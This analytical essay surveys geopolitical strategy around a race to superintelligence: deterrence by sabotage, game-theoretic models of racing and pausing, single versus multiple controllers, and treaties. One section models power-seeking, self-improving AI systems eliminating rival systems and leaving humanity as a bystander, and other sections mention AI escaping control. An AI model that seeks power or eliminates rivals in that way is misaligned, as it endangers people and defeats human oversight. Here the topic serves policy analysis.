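*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the research organisation RAND, objects that there is no obvious point at which to attack. AI can take over AI research gradually, without a distinct event comparable to a missile launch. Anthropic, for example, estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research. A rival that read this figure would have to decide whether to act at 50 percent, at 90 percent or only when no people were involved.

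Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line, but they argue that a huge fleet of AIs designing their successors without human help would clearly justify sabotage. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They did not define "sufficiently", yet no rival has shut down the American power grid.

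The comparison is limited because everyone would know that an attack had shut down the grid, and the United States could then decide how to respond, whereas a rival has to recognise a recursion before it produces a decisive advantage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the rival might have only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if waiting for a recursion would leave too little time to act. But earlier red lines would also restrict more of companies' ordinary commercial work.

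### What delay would achieve

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not stop a state from pursuing superintelligence. The state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. Suppose a project costs 1, success is worth 100, and rivals have a 90 percent chance of stopping it. Trying is still worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, while giving up is worth nothing. Rivals would have to threaten more than the loss of the project to deter such a state.

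Sabotage might also achieve only a delay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could not plausibly halt AI progress permanently, because chips and algorithms would keep improving even if deterrence held back the most advanced systems for a while. The paper still sees some value in mutual deterrence, which would lead both sides to slow down rather than speed up, as they would in a race.

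Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs to work only for some years, until states can set up more dependable inspections. A state determined to continue would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn how far it was prepared to go.

The value of a delay depends on who is ahead afterwards. If sabotage sets a project back by six months when it was four months ahead, the attacker gains a two-month lead, and the victim now has the same reason the attacker had to fear being left behind for good. Sabotage may just change which side is tempted to attack next, unless each side can keep holding the other back or they use the time to reach an agreement.

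### Attribution and retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics of MAIM, doubt that states could reliably identify and retaliate against whoever sabotaged an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. In their view, sabotage is meant to stop a project that rivals see as an imminent threat, and the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it couldn't tell who was responsible.

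This answers the objection from the attacker's point of view. The victim still has to decide what to do, and it might blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early, limited attacks can warn a state that it has crossed a line. But their original paper points out that training a large model is unpredictable enough to hide some kinds of sabotage. A government that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault will miss the warning.

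Mueller notes that the attacks that are easiest to hide may also do the least damage. A large attack would be obvious, and the victim would probably want to respond. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI projects in return might not deter it, because a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own weaker projects. The victim would have to threaten something else the attacker valued, which could spread the conflict. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so it considers the basic threat behind MAIM not credible.

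Rehman and his co-authors call the threat of preventive attack "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and they expect international norms to change as governments come to see the danger. Norms may change, but a government whose companies were building commercial AI would be unlikely to see an attack on them as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a race could end in war. They suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

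### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses game theory to argue that states would not slow down on their own when AI became dangerous. If they did, sabotage would matter less. The paper models a state's decision to deploy its own AGI before a rival does, not a decision to attack the rival.

He begins with a nuclear comparison. A state considering a first strike has a chance π of disarming its rival. The attempt costs *I*, and if it fails the attacker suffers damage *D*. If it does nothing, it survives. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize *V* satisfies

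*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must exceed about 12 when π is 0.9, and 910 when π is 0.1. The prize must also be larger if the war would be more destructive.

In the AI race, π is the chance that a deployed AGI is safe, *I* is the cost of deploying it and *D* is the harm each state suffers if the AGI causes a catastrophe. The state that deploys first wins the prize *V* if the AGI is safe, so its expected payoff is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. The other state gets no prize but would suffer the same harm in a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −(1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs and cancels when a state compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is.

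| π | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |

Suppose π is 0.9 and the prize is 5. A state that deploys first expects 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, and a state that lets its rival deploy first expects −10. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let its rival do so. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 1.1 to 12.2. If *D* rose to 1,000, the upper end would rise to about 112 and the lower end would stay the same.

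A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 89 percent, going first reduces the expected damage by 1 unit. That reduction alone justifies deployment, even if there is no prize for going first. The same belief could also lead the state to see sabotaging its rival as a benefit to everyone.

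This result depends on several assumptions, the most questionable of which is that the winner dominates completely. In the full model, the loser keeps a share *S* of the prize, and the threshold for going first becomes *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). Tan sets *S* near zero because he expects the first AGI to end the other state's sovereignty. If the states shared the prize equally, going first would bring no advantage and the suicide region would disappear. A smaller share would make less difference. With *D* back at 100 and π at 0.9, a share of 25 percent raises the threshold only from 1.1 to 2.2, and the region disappears only when the loser's share reaches about 48 percent.

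Incomplete dominance matters more if the loser can still punish the winner, an ability Fearon expects nuclear states to keep. Suppose the rival could credibly impose a loss of *K* on any state that deployed first. Only the winner would bear this loss, so it would not cancel out, and the threshold would become (*I* + *K*)/π. If *K* were 10, the threshold would be 12.2, the same as for the nuclear strike. Tan suggests a legal version, in which a developer would forfeit a large deposit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. MAIM would rely on the threat of attack instead, but losing the project might not be a sufficient penalty, because in this example the penalty would have to be ten times the cost of deployment to reach the nuclear-strike threshold.

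The model also assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. If the chance of this were only 50%, waiting would sometimes avoid the catastrophe, and the threshold for going first would rise from 1.1 to 6.7. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race at all. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The suicide region is therefore best read as a warning about the end of a race in which neither side expects any restraint.

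Tan's account of inspections complicates the case for MAIM. If inspections showed that a rival was years from AGI, the leader could be more careful. But if they showed that the leader was about to succeed, the rival might rush out an unsafe system of its own or launch a preventive attack.

### Reasons to expect no attack

Whether any of these fears leads to an attack depends on what leaders believe about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals, and sets out a framework of variables that shape the risk. The newsletter Import AI summarised the answer in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". It saw a dilemma,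 because telling officials how much AI could change the world might make them more likely to attack. MAIM has the same problem, since its threats are credible only if leaders take superintelligence seriously enough to consider using force.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over superintelligence. It is still theoretical, and policymakers without direct evidence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research.

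History supports the point about nuclear weapons, though there are few cases. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before its first test, but decided against it.

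The expectation that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may be weaker. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders are clearly paying attention to AI, although the slogan is not evidence that Trump would risk war over it.

Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American progress. It could let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and try to use them better. An attack would interfere with that plan, while spying would help it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks it would take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. If he is right, a state that fell behind would have time to respond in less dangerous ways.

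These reasons would be weaker in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a state might take a similar risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on it or weaken its economy, even if AI played no part in starting the war.

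### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups the ways of averting a preventive attack into three. One is to "protect and preempt", which means making an attack likely to fail. A state can spread its computing across several sites, hide or harden the most important ones, and prepare to rebuild what it loses. These measures work whether or not the attacker believes anyone's threats. But the state has to pay for most of them in advance, they may slow its own research, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Preempting would mean striking the rival's means of attack before it could use them, which could start the war the policy was supposed to prevent.

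In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in the race. This conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Protecting a data centre gives its owner less to fear from a rival, but it may also convince the rival to attack before the protection is complete.

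The second approach, "threaten and respond", relies on retaliation. It may cost less than protecting everything, and Mueller expects American and Chinese nuclear and conventional forces to discourage large attacks. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, because the victim may not know who was responsible or may not want to risk escalation. Mueller mentions that a state could make its threat more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, since an attack would then be more likely to provoke a severe response. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing them away from civilians, to limit deaths if an attack happens. Precise red lines involve a similar trade-off, because an opponent that knows exactly where a line is can safely go up to it.

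Mueller's third approach, "reassure and reward", makes leaving the rival alone more attractive, for example by sharing technology. Of the three, only this approach deals directly with a government's fear of what will happen if it waits. Mueller compares the position Chinese leaders would be in if they faced decisive defeat in the race to AGI with Japan's in 1941, when strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war.

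## Whether one controller would be safer than several

A single controller would have no rival to race against, and nobody would be strong enough to attack it. Some people who worry about the AI race therefore want one actor to win it, provided it is the right one. Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued about how many great powers make for the most peace. Their theories assume that other states can resist even the strongest one, so they may not apply to a single controller.

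### How many powers make for peace

In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that a world of two tight blocs is much less stable than one with several powers, although they thought that even the latter would destroy itself in the long run. With five powers, each has to divide its attention among four others instead of watching a single rival, and an opponent on one question may be a partner on the next. Their definition of stability requires that no single nation become dominant, so a world under a single controller would not count as stable, however peaceful it was.

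Waltz argued in the same year that two powers were safer because each superpower knew whom to watch, feared the other's retaliation and could restrain its own allies, as the United States restrained Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956. He also thought that divided attention led to miscalculation, whereas Deutsch and Singer thought it had a calming effect. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he added that uncertainty about relative strength grows with the number of powers, and that it is hard to judge whether a coalition will hold together.

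Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that a world with one leading power was both durable and peaceful. No other state could hope to win a long rivalry with the United States, so none would start one. The United States could also settle quarrels among lesser states, since everyone knew that the side it backed would win. He saw the main danger as the United States losing interest and withdrawing.

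Monteiro agrees that a single great power has no other great power to fight, but he expects other wars. A weak state threatened by one great power may find protection from another, but not if there is only one. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." A weak state in this position has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the great power has a strong reason to attack before the weak state gets them.

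Monteiro's count of wars seems to support him. It uses "great-power years", so two great powers over ten years make 20.

| | Many powers, 1816–1945 | Two powers, 1946–1989 | One power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of those years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Calendar years per war | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.5 |

The United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years in which it was the only great power. But dividing by great-power years makes this period look worse than it was for the world as a whole, because only one great power is included in the total. Measured in calendar years, wars involving a great power were most frequent when there were many great powers and least frequent when there were two. The count also ignores the size of the wars, and both world wars were fought when there were many great powers.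 Monteiro considers the period since 1990 too short to test a theory like his.

### If nobody could resist the strongest

Neither Deutsch and Singer's mechanism nor Waltz's would restrain a single controller, because the first requires several governments that can choose whom to oppose and the second requires two that fear each other. Governments would be less likely to misjudge each other's strength, since everyone would know who would win a war, but the controller's intentions would matter far more. Monteiro quotes Waltz's warning that even when a dominant power shows restraint, "weaker states will worry about its future behavior".

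Wohlforth's mechanism would work better than it did in the 1990s. Lesser states would have even less reason to fight each other if the controller could stop any war with little effort or loss. The controller would still have to care enough to intervene.

The wars that Monteiro describes might also become rarer. In his account, a weak state fights even though it will probably lose, because giving in would certainly bring the result it fears. Against a single controller, fighting would certainly fail too, so the state would no longer have that reason to fight. But weak states would depend on the controller's goodwill even more than they depended on America's. Wars might become rarer only because weak states submitted, just as there would have been no war on Melos if the islanders had submitted. The polarity dispute therefore gives some reason to expect fewer wars under a single controller,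 but no reason to expect the controller to treat people well.

### The case for one controller

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers cannot. The race to develop AI is one example. Rendall and colleagues point out that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so the least careful project may finish first and the others may cut corners to keep up. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

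Even projects that try to be careful will disagree about what is safe. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system by mistake. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. A controller that closed nine of the projects would reduce that chance to 5 percent, if the remaining project was as careful as the rest.

That last condition may well fail, because a controller can end the race only after somebody has won it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one in four if one nation attempts dominance, and three in four for an attempt at a multipolar arrangement. The reasoning behind these guesses is sensible. A secret bid for dominance leaves little time for safety work and might provoke an attack. The post adds that secrecy favours governments willing to restrict their researchers' movements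 and communications around the clock, so the contest may favour the kind of government most people would least want to win.

A controller could also impose the same safety rules on everyone, which no government can do today. This would improve safety only if the controller chose good rules, and nobody could force the controller to follow any.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) gives the most serious reason for wanting something like a singleton. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from metal, glass and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 8,000 people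 today, and a balance of power among states would do little to stop them.

Bostrom's hypothesis, which he does not claim to have proved, is that some level of technology will make devastation extremely likely unless the world develops much stronger policing and global governance. Advanced AI could be the technology that causes this devastation, or it could help people invent one that does. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so inspecting a few large data centres would no longer be enough.

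A government able to watch everyone closely enough to stop a home-made weapon could also stop any opposition. Several states could share the policing instead, as they already share some of the work of guarding nuclear material. That would be safer for liberty, but a single state that refused to take part could shelter the people the others were looking for. The power required for this policing depends on how easy the weapon is to make, which nobody knows in advance.

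### One controller led by democracies

Two well-known proposals from 2024 would put democracies in charge. In one, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race ahead and then, if necessary, use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Once its victory was clear, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. In the passage Amadori and colleagues quote, the United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on who could build it.

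Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies could turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage". He thought the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. The members of his proposed coalition could restrain one another if each had its own powerful AI, but if one member ran all the best systems, the others would be more like its client states.

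The United States was not a single controller in 1991, though, because other states could still resist it. An advantage of that size would be too small to police the whole world for dangerous technology, and a much larger one would remove that resistance. So even if one thinks the United States behaved well then, the comparison can't show that an irresistible coalition of democracies would do the same.

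Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would reach the deal. China might attack before the United States succeeded. The United States would also have to choose to use its lead to work on safety. They say the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that its goals match what people want.

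People may also judge a single controller more favourably if they expect to be on its side. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing*, a paper on whether a world with many powers is more dangerous for the United States, notes that policymakers tend to favour whichever system they think will be best for their own country.

### The case for several

With several powers, one government's mistake need not spread to the others. In 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, whom Stalin supported. Biologists in other countries carried on, and Soviet scientists could cite their results when they campaigned against Lysenko, who lost his influence in the mid-1960s. If one government had controlled all research, Lysenko's opponents might have had no such results to cite.

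Having several powers protects against one power's mistakes only when the rest of the world survives them. An engineered disease or an AI that escapes control would not stay inside the country that made it, and more independent powers would mean more places where such a mistake could happen.

When there are several powers, people may also be able to leave one for another. Around three million people left East Germany before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. The state lost doctors and engineers, so the threat of more departures could benefit even the people who stayed. But a government can stop people from leaving, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall, and other countries can refuse to admit refugees. Most countries turned away most of the Jews who tried to flee Nazi Germany.

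A third argument is that a single controller could make its moral mistakes permanent. In 1750 nearly every major government allowed slavery. If a single controller had fixed that era's laws in place and used obedient machines to enforce them, it is hard to see how abolition could have happened. As it was, Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s and pressed other states to follow. Even a controller with very good values today would probably be wrong about something that later generations would want to correct.

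However, competition also shapes values, possibly for the worse. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI systems that don't prioritise gaining power will lose influence to systems that do. The world could then end up with values that nobody chose and that no power could abandon on its own without losing influence, whereas a single controller could at least decide to stop competing.

Finally, if there are several powers, one that breaks its promises can be held to them by the others. This matters most for treaties, but strong states don't always use that ability to protect weak ones, as the partition of Poland showed.

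The choice also depends on how long each danger lasts. Suppose a single controller has a 30 percent chance of being terrible, settled at the start. If several powers run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year, their total risk passes 30 percent after 36 years. If they cut the annual risk to 0.1 percent, that takes more than 350 years. Someone who expects agreements to make rivalry steadily safer should prefer several powers, while someone who thinks the danger will stay high has a reason to gamble on a single controller. The gamble is harder to justify if people could never remove a bad controller, because starting with several powers leaves the option of uniting later.

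### When the powers are AI systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favor several powers over one in a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum. The powers they consider are AI systems that act for themselves, plan strategically, seek power and can improve their own abilities. In their example, each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of systems survives, about 10 percent will be friendly, giving people some powerful advocates.

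Whether several AI systems would be safer than one depends on how many friendly systems people need. If each of 20 systems independently had a 10 percent chance of being friendly, the chance of at least two friendly systems would be about 61 percent, but the chance of at least five would be only about 4 percent. People should therefore prefer 20 systems if two friendly ones would be enough for them to survive, but a single system if they would need five. Independence is also doubtful, since companies train their systems in similar ways, and 20 systems that shared the same flaw would be no safer than one.

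Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then model whether the first system could eliminate the second. Let *A* be the time an attack takes to prepare, *D* the time a defence takes, and *L* the time by which the second system lags behind. The attack succeeds if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

In one of their examples, *A* is 100, *D* is 50 and *L* is 51. If the unit is days, the attack comes on day 100 and the defence would have been ready on day 101. If limits on computing make both attack and defence take half as long again, the attack comes on day 150 but the defence is ready on day 126, so both systems survive. The time each system needs to become capable of attack or defence makes no difference, because it is the same for both in the model and cancels out.

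In another example, the lag between the two systems is probably months, while attacks and defences take days. The first system then has at least a 92 percent chance of eliminating the second. Several powers are more likely to survive if people find and patch weaknesses in AI systems beforehand, if no system can be sure it is ahead, or if there are more rivals to defeat. An attacker with an independent 90 percent chance against each of five rivals has only a 59 percent chance of defeating them all. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that encouraging more AI projects could make people less safe overall, because it would be harder to prevent anyone from building dangerous systems.

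Their model leaves out bargaining because of the commitment problem that Fearon described in relations between states, but they accept that the leader might keep a bargain if it gained enough from trade.

A preference for several governments doesn't by itself imply a preference for several independent AI systems. When several governments balance one another, most people are citizens of a state that has some reason to protect them. Among several AI systems, humanity would be more like a small state surrounded by great powers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, but these states usually have something to contribute, such as soldiers, bases or votes. People might have nothing that the AI systems needed. The systems could divide up what belonged to people without breaking any promise to each other, or people could die as bystanders in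 a war between them.

### A democracy that promises to leave others alone

Suppose the best version of Aschenbrenner's plan succeeds. A democracy gains a decisive advantage, its leaders are decent people, and they promise not to interfere with any other country. For the others to rely on that promise, all of these things would have to be true:

- They can tell whether the advantage is already decisive.
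- The leaders who made the promise control the AI, and nobody can secretly turn it to another purpose.
- The leaders mean what they say.
- Their successors will feel bound by it, and the country will remain a democracy.
- Both sides agree on what counts as interference.
- Someone is able and willing to stop a breach.

The timing of the promise is a reason to doubt it. Aschenbrenner wants to make the promise partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage, and a government with bad intentions would have the same reason to make it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a leading state that uses token concessions to gain a few more months and secretly completes its advantage. Suppose other governments think there is a 70 percent chance that the leaders are sincere. If sincere leaders would always make the promise and insincere ones would make it 90 percent of the time, the promise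 should raise that figure only to 72 percent. Years of good behaviour beforehand would help somewhat more, although a rising state's friendliness is hard to trust.

Elections make the problem harder. If each four-year term brings a 5 percent chance of a government that would break the promise, the chance of at least one such government is about 46 percent over 48 years and 72 percent over a century. Even one might do lasting harm, because a country that had lost its independence could not count on the next election to restore it. Democracy does have the advantage that voters might remove a bad government before it did much harm, but they would have to care about what it was doing abroad.

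Waltz gives reasons to doubt that a democracy with dominant power would use it safely. He concludes that democracies rarely fight each other, but that "the internal excellence of states is a brittle basis of peace". The United States undermined Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile, without openly using force. In 1965 it sent 23,000 troops to the Dominican Republic within a week. Waltz says they toppled the elected president, Juan Bosch, but Dominican officers had deposed him in 1963, and the troops arrived while his supporters were fighting to bring him back. In both cases, a powerful democracy decided that a weaker country could not be left to choose its own government. Waltz thinks democracies can be especially dangerous to countries they regard as undemocratic, because their citizens may see a war as a crusade.

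The deal would also put even a well-meaning controller in conflict, because it would promise not to interfere but would have to stop other countries from building dangerous AI. That could mean inspecting their laboratories, limiting their computers and perhaps using force against a government that refused. The easier superintelligence became to build, the more of ordinary life the controller would have to watch. The people being watched could believe the controller had broken its promise, even if it sincerely believed it was keeping it.

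If a democracy were the single controller, then by definition no foreign state could stop it from breaking a treaty. Its own courts and voters might, but foreigners would have no vote and perhaps no right to sue. Even a right to sue might not protect them, since the Kiowa sued when the United States broke its treaty with them, and they lost.

Other countries might accept the offer anyway, since refusing could leave them worse off. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate because it would have no other option. But a government that signed for that reason would still have reason to develop its own AI in secret, and the controller would have reason to look for secret projects.

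## Agreements meant to survive a shift in power

If nobody can enforce an agreement once one side has pulled ahead, the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then or include something the leader can't easily undo. Some proposals limit training to make the shift in power smaller. Others store chips abroad so that the leader has more to lose by breaking the agreement. Inspections would let rivals see more of what the leader is doing, and domestic laws would restrict what it can do.

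| What the proposal changes | Examples | Would it bind a party nobody can punish? | When it has to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or speed of the shift | Limits on training, a moratorium, a joint project | No, but it might keep such a party from emerging | Before any lead is decisive |
| Cost of a breach | Nuclear forces that survive an attack, chips held abroad | No, it works by keeping every party punishable | While others still have something to withhold or destroy |
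| What others can see | Inspections, labels on military AI | No | Before there is much to hide |
| The leader's freedom to defect | War-powers laws, AI that refuses to break treaties | Perhaps, if the leader can't remove it | While the leader still needs people who could object |

Most of these measures keep every party vulnerable to action by the others. They could prevent a single controller from emerging, but few would restrain one that already existed.

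### Slowing or stopping the race

People were arguing about arms control for AI long before the current race. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, describes a dispute over whether regulation could slow the development of machines that design their own successors. Supporters wanted more time to make such machines safe. Opponents argued that competition between countries would defeat any rule, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman asks how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

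A government that lost control of superintelligence would endanger itself as well as its enemies, which gives governments a reason to make an agreement. But software is much easier to hide than plutonium, so an agreement on AI would be harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bases its case for an agreement on the danger that superintelligence poses to whoever builds it. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed safely, while letting people keep the safe applications they already have. Earlier that year, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposed an international body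 that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict research.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat on the treaty, since it would be racing towards its own destruction, but one that thought the danger small would still have the usual reasons. The treaty would therefore need little enforcement among governments that agreed with MIRI, but strong inspections for the rest.

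The treaty would also have to come early. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against merely preparing to halt AI research later, because the situation may not become any clearer before it is too late. It also cites nuclear precedents, including the 1991 START treaty, which took nine years to negotiate. Researchers published the design behind today's language models only nine years before 2026.

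A halt would leave the parties in their present order, with the United States well ahead in computing power. China might object to being kept behind, as Japanese officers objected to the 5-to-3 naval ratio. But if China expected to fall further behind in an open race, a halt could still be better for it, as the ratio was for Japan.

A joint project would deal with the ranking more directly by giving every partner the same advance at the same time. But the country hosting the computers could seize them. Partners could reduce that risk by splitting the hardware between countries so that no site could run the system alone. They would have to do this before the system became valuable enough to steal.

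### When a state would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that a moratorium could serve a state's own interests. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, models a leader and a laggard. Each either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control and ruins everyone. The choice depends on four variables:

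- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes it harder to predict the winner from the gap.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 percent when they are equal. Let *P* be a state's own chance of winning in that case, *s* the chance that a racing winner's system is safe (0.85), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ the boost from racing. A state does better to pause, if its rival is pausing, when

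*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

It does better to pause even while its rival races when

*C* ≥ *sW*(*e*^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Suppose the states are equal, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Above about 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does, which they call "Safe Harmony". Between these two thresholds is "Trust", where each state pauses only if it expects the other to. If one state is far enough ahead, "Subversion" can also occur, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

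| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | None | Above 2.2 |
| Equal states, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | None | Above 5.9 |
| Gap of 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

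A pause becomes easier if the winner gains less or if nobody can be confident of winning. A lead can make a pause harder or easier, depending on *C*. If *C* is 3, two equal states could pause together if they trusted each other, but once one is 0.2 ahead, the laggard races even if the leader pauses. If *C* is 5, the lead helps, because the leader pauses without needing any assurance and the laggard then does better to pause too.

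In Tan's "suicide region", waiting made nobody safer. These results are more hopeful because a state that pauses might still win, and its system would then be safe.

That assumption also limits what the model can show about a shift in power. Two states that "pause" are still competing, and one eventually wins safely. If *W* is 1, the other gets nothing. The model therefore shows when states would stop being reckless, but not when they would give up a chance of dominance. A state that expected to lose the careful contest might still want to attack, but the model doesn't include that option.

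Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. The states choose only once, although a real government could pause for a while and then sprint. There are only two competitors, and more would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain. The race ends when one side wins, and each country acts as a single decision-maker that faces no elections.

They argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as costly, but their evidence comes mainly from 2023 to 2025. It includes expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Leaders also have to believe that the risk is 15 percent. If it is only 2 percent, and cutting corners gives a correspondingly smaller boost, the lower threshold in the first case rises from 1.6 to about 3.5. A government that took extinction seriously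 would put *C* far above either figure, so the obstacle is more likely to be that leaders doubt the risk than that the threshold is too high.

### Keeping a breach expensive

A nuclear force that can survive an attack gives rivals a reason to keep an agreement even if they don't feel bound by it. Rivals could therefore agree to leave each other's submarines and command systems alone, and each could respond on its own if the other broke the deal. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), an account from a Russian state outlet, reports that on 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The declaration states the reason for restraint but does nothing to preserve it, and a country that became able to disarm the others might no longer think a nuclear war was unwinnable.

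States can also depend on each other for things they need every day. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He mentions that the United States could even reassure rivals by leaving its AI industry open to attack. This would work only if the rivals believed they could do enough damage to deter the United States, and Mueller points out that that would be hard to arrange because the American industry is so large and spread out.

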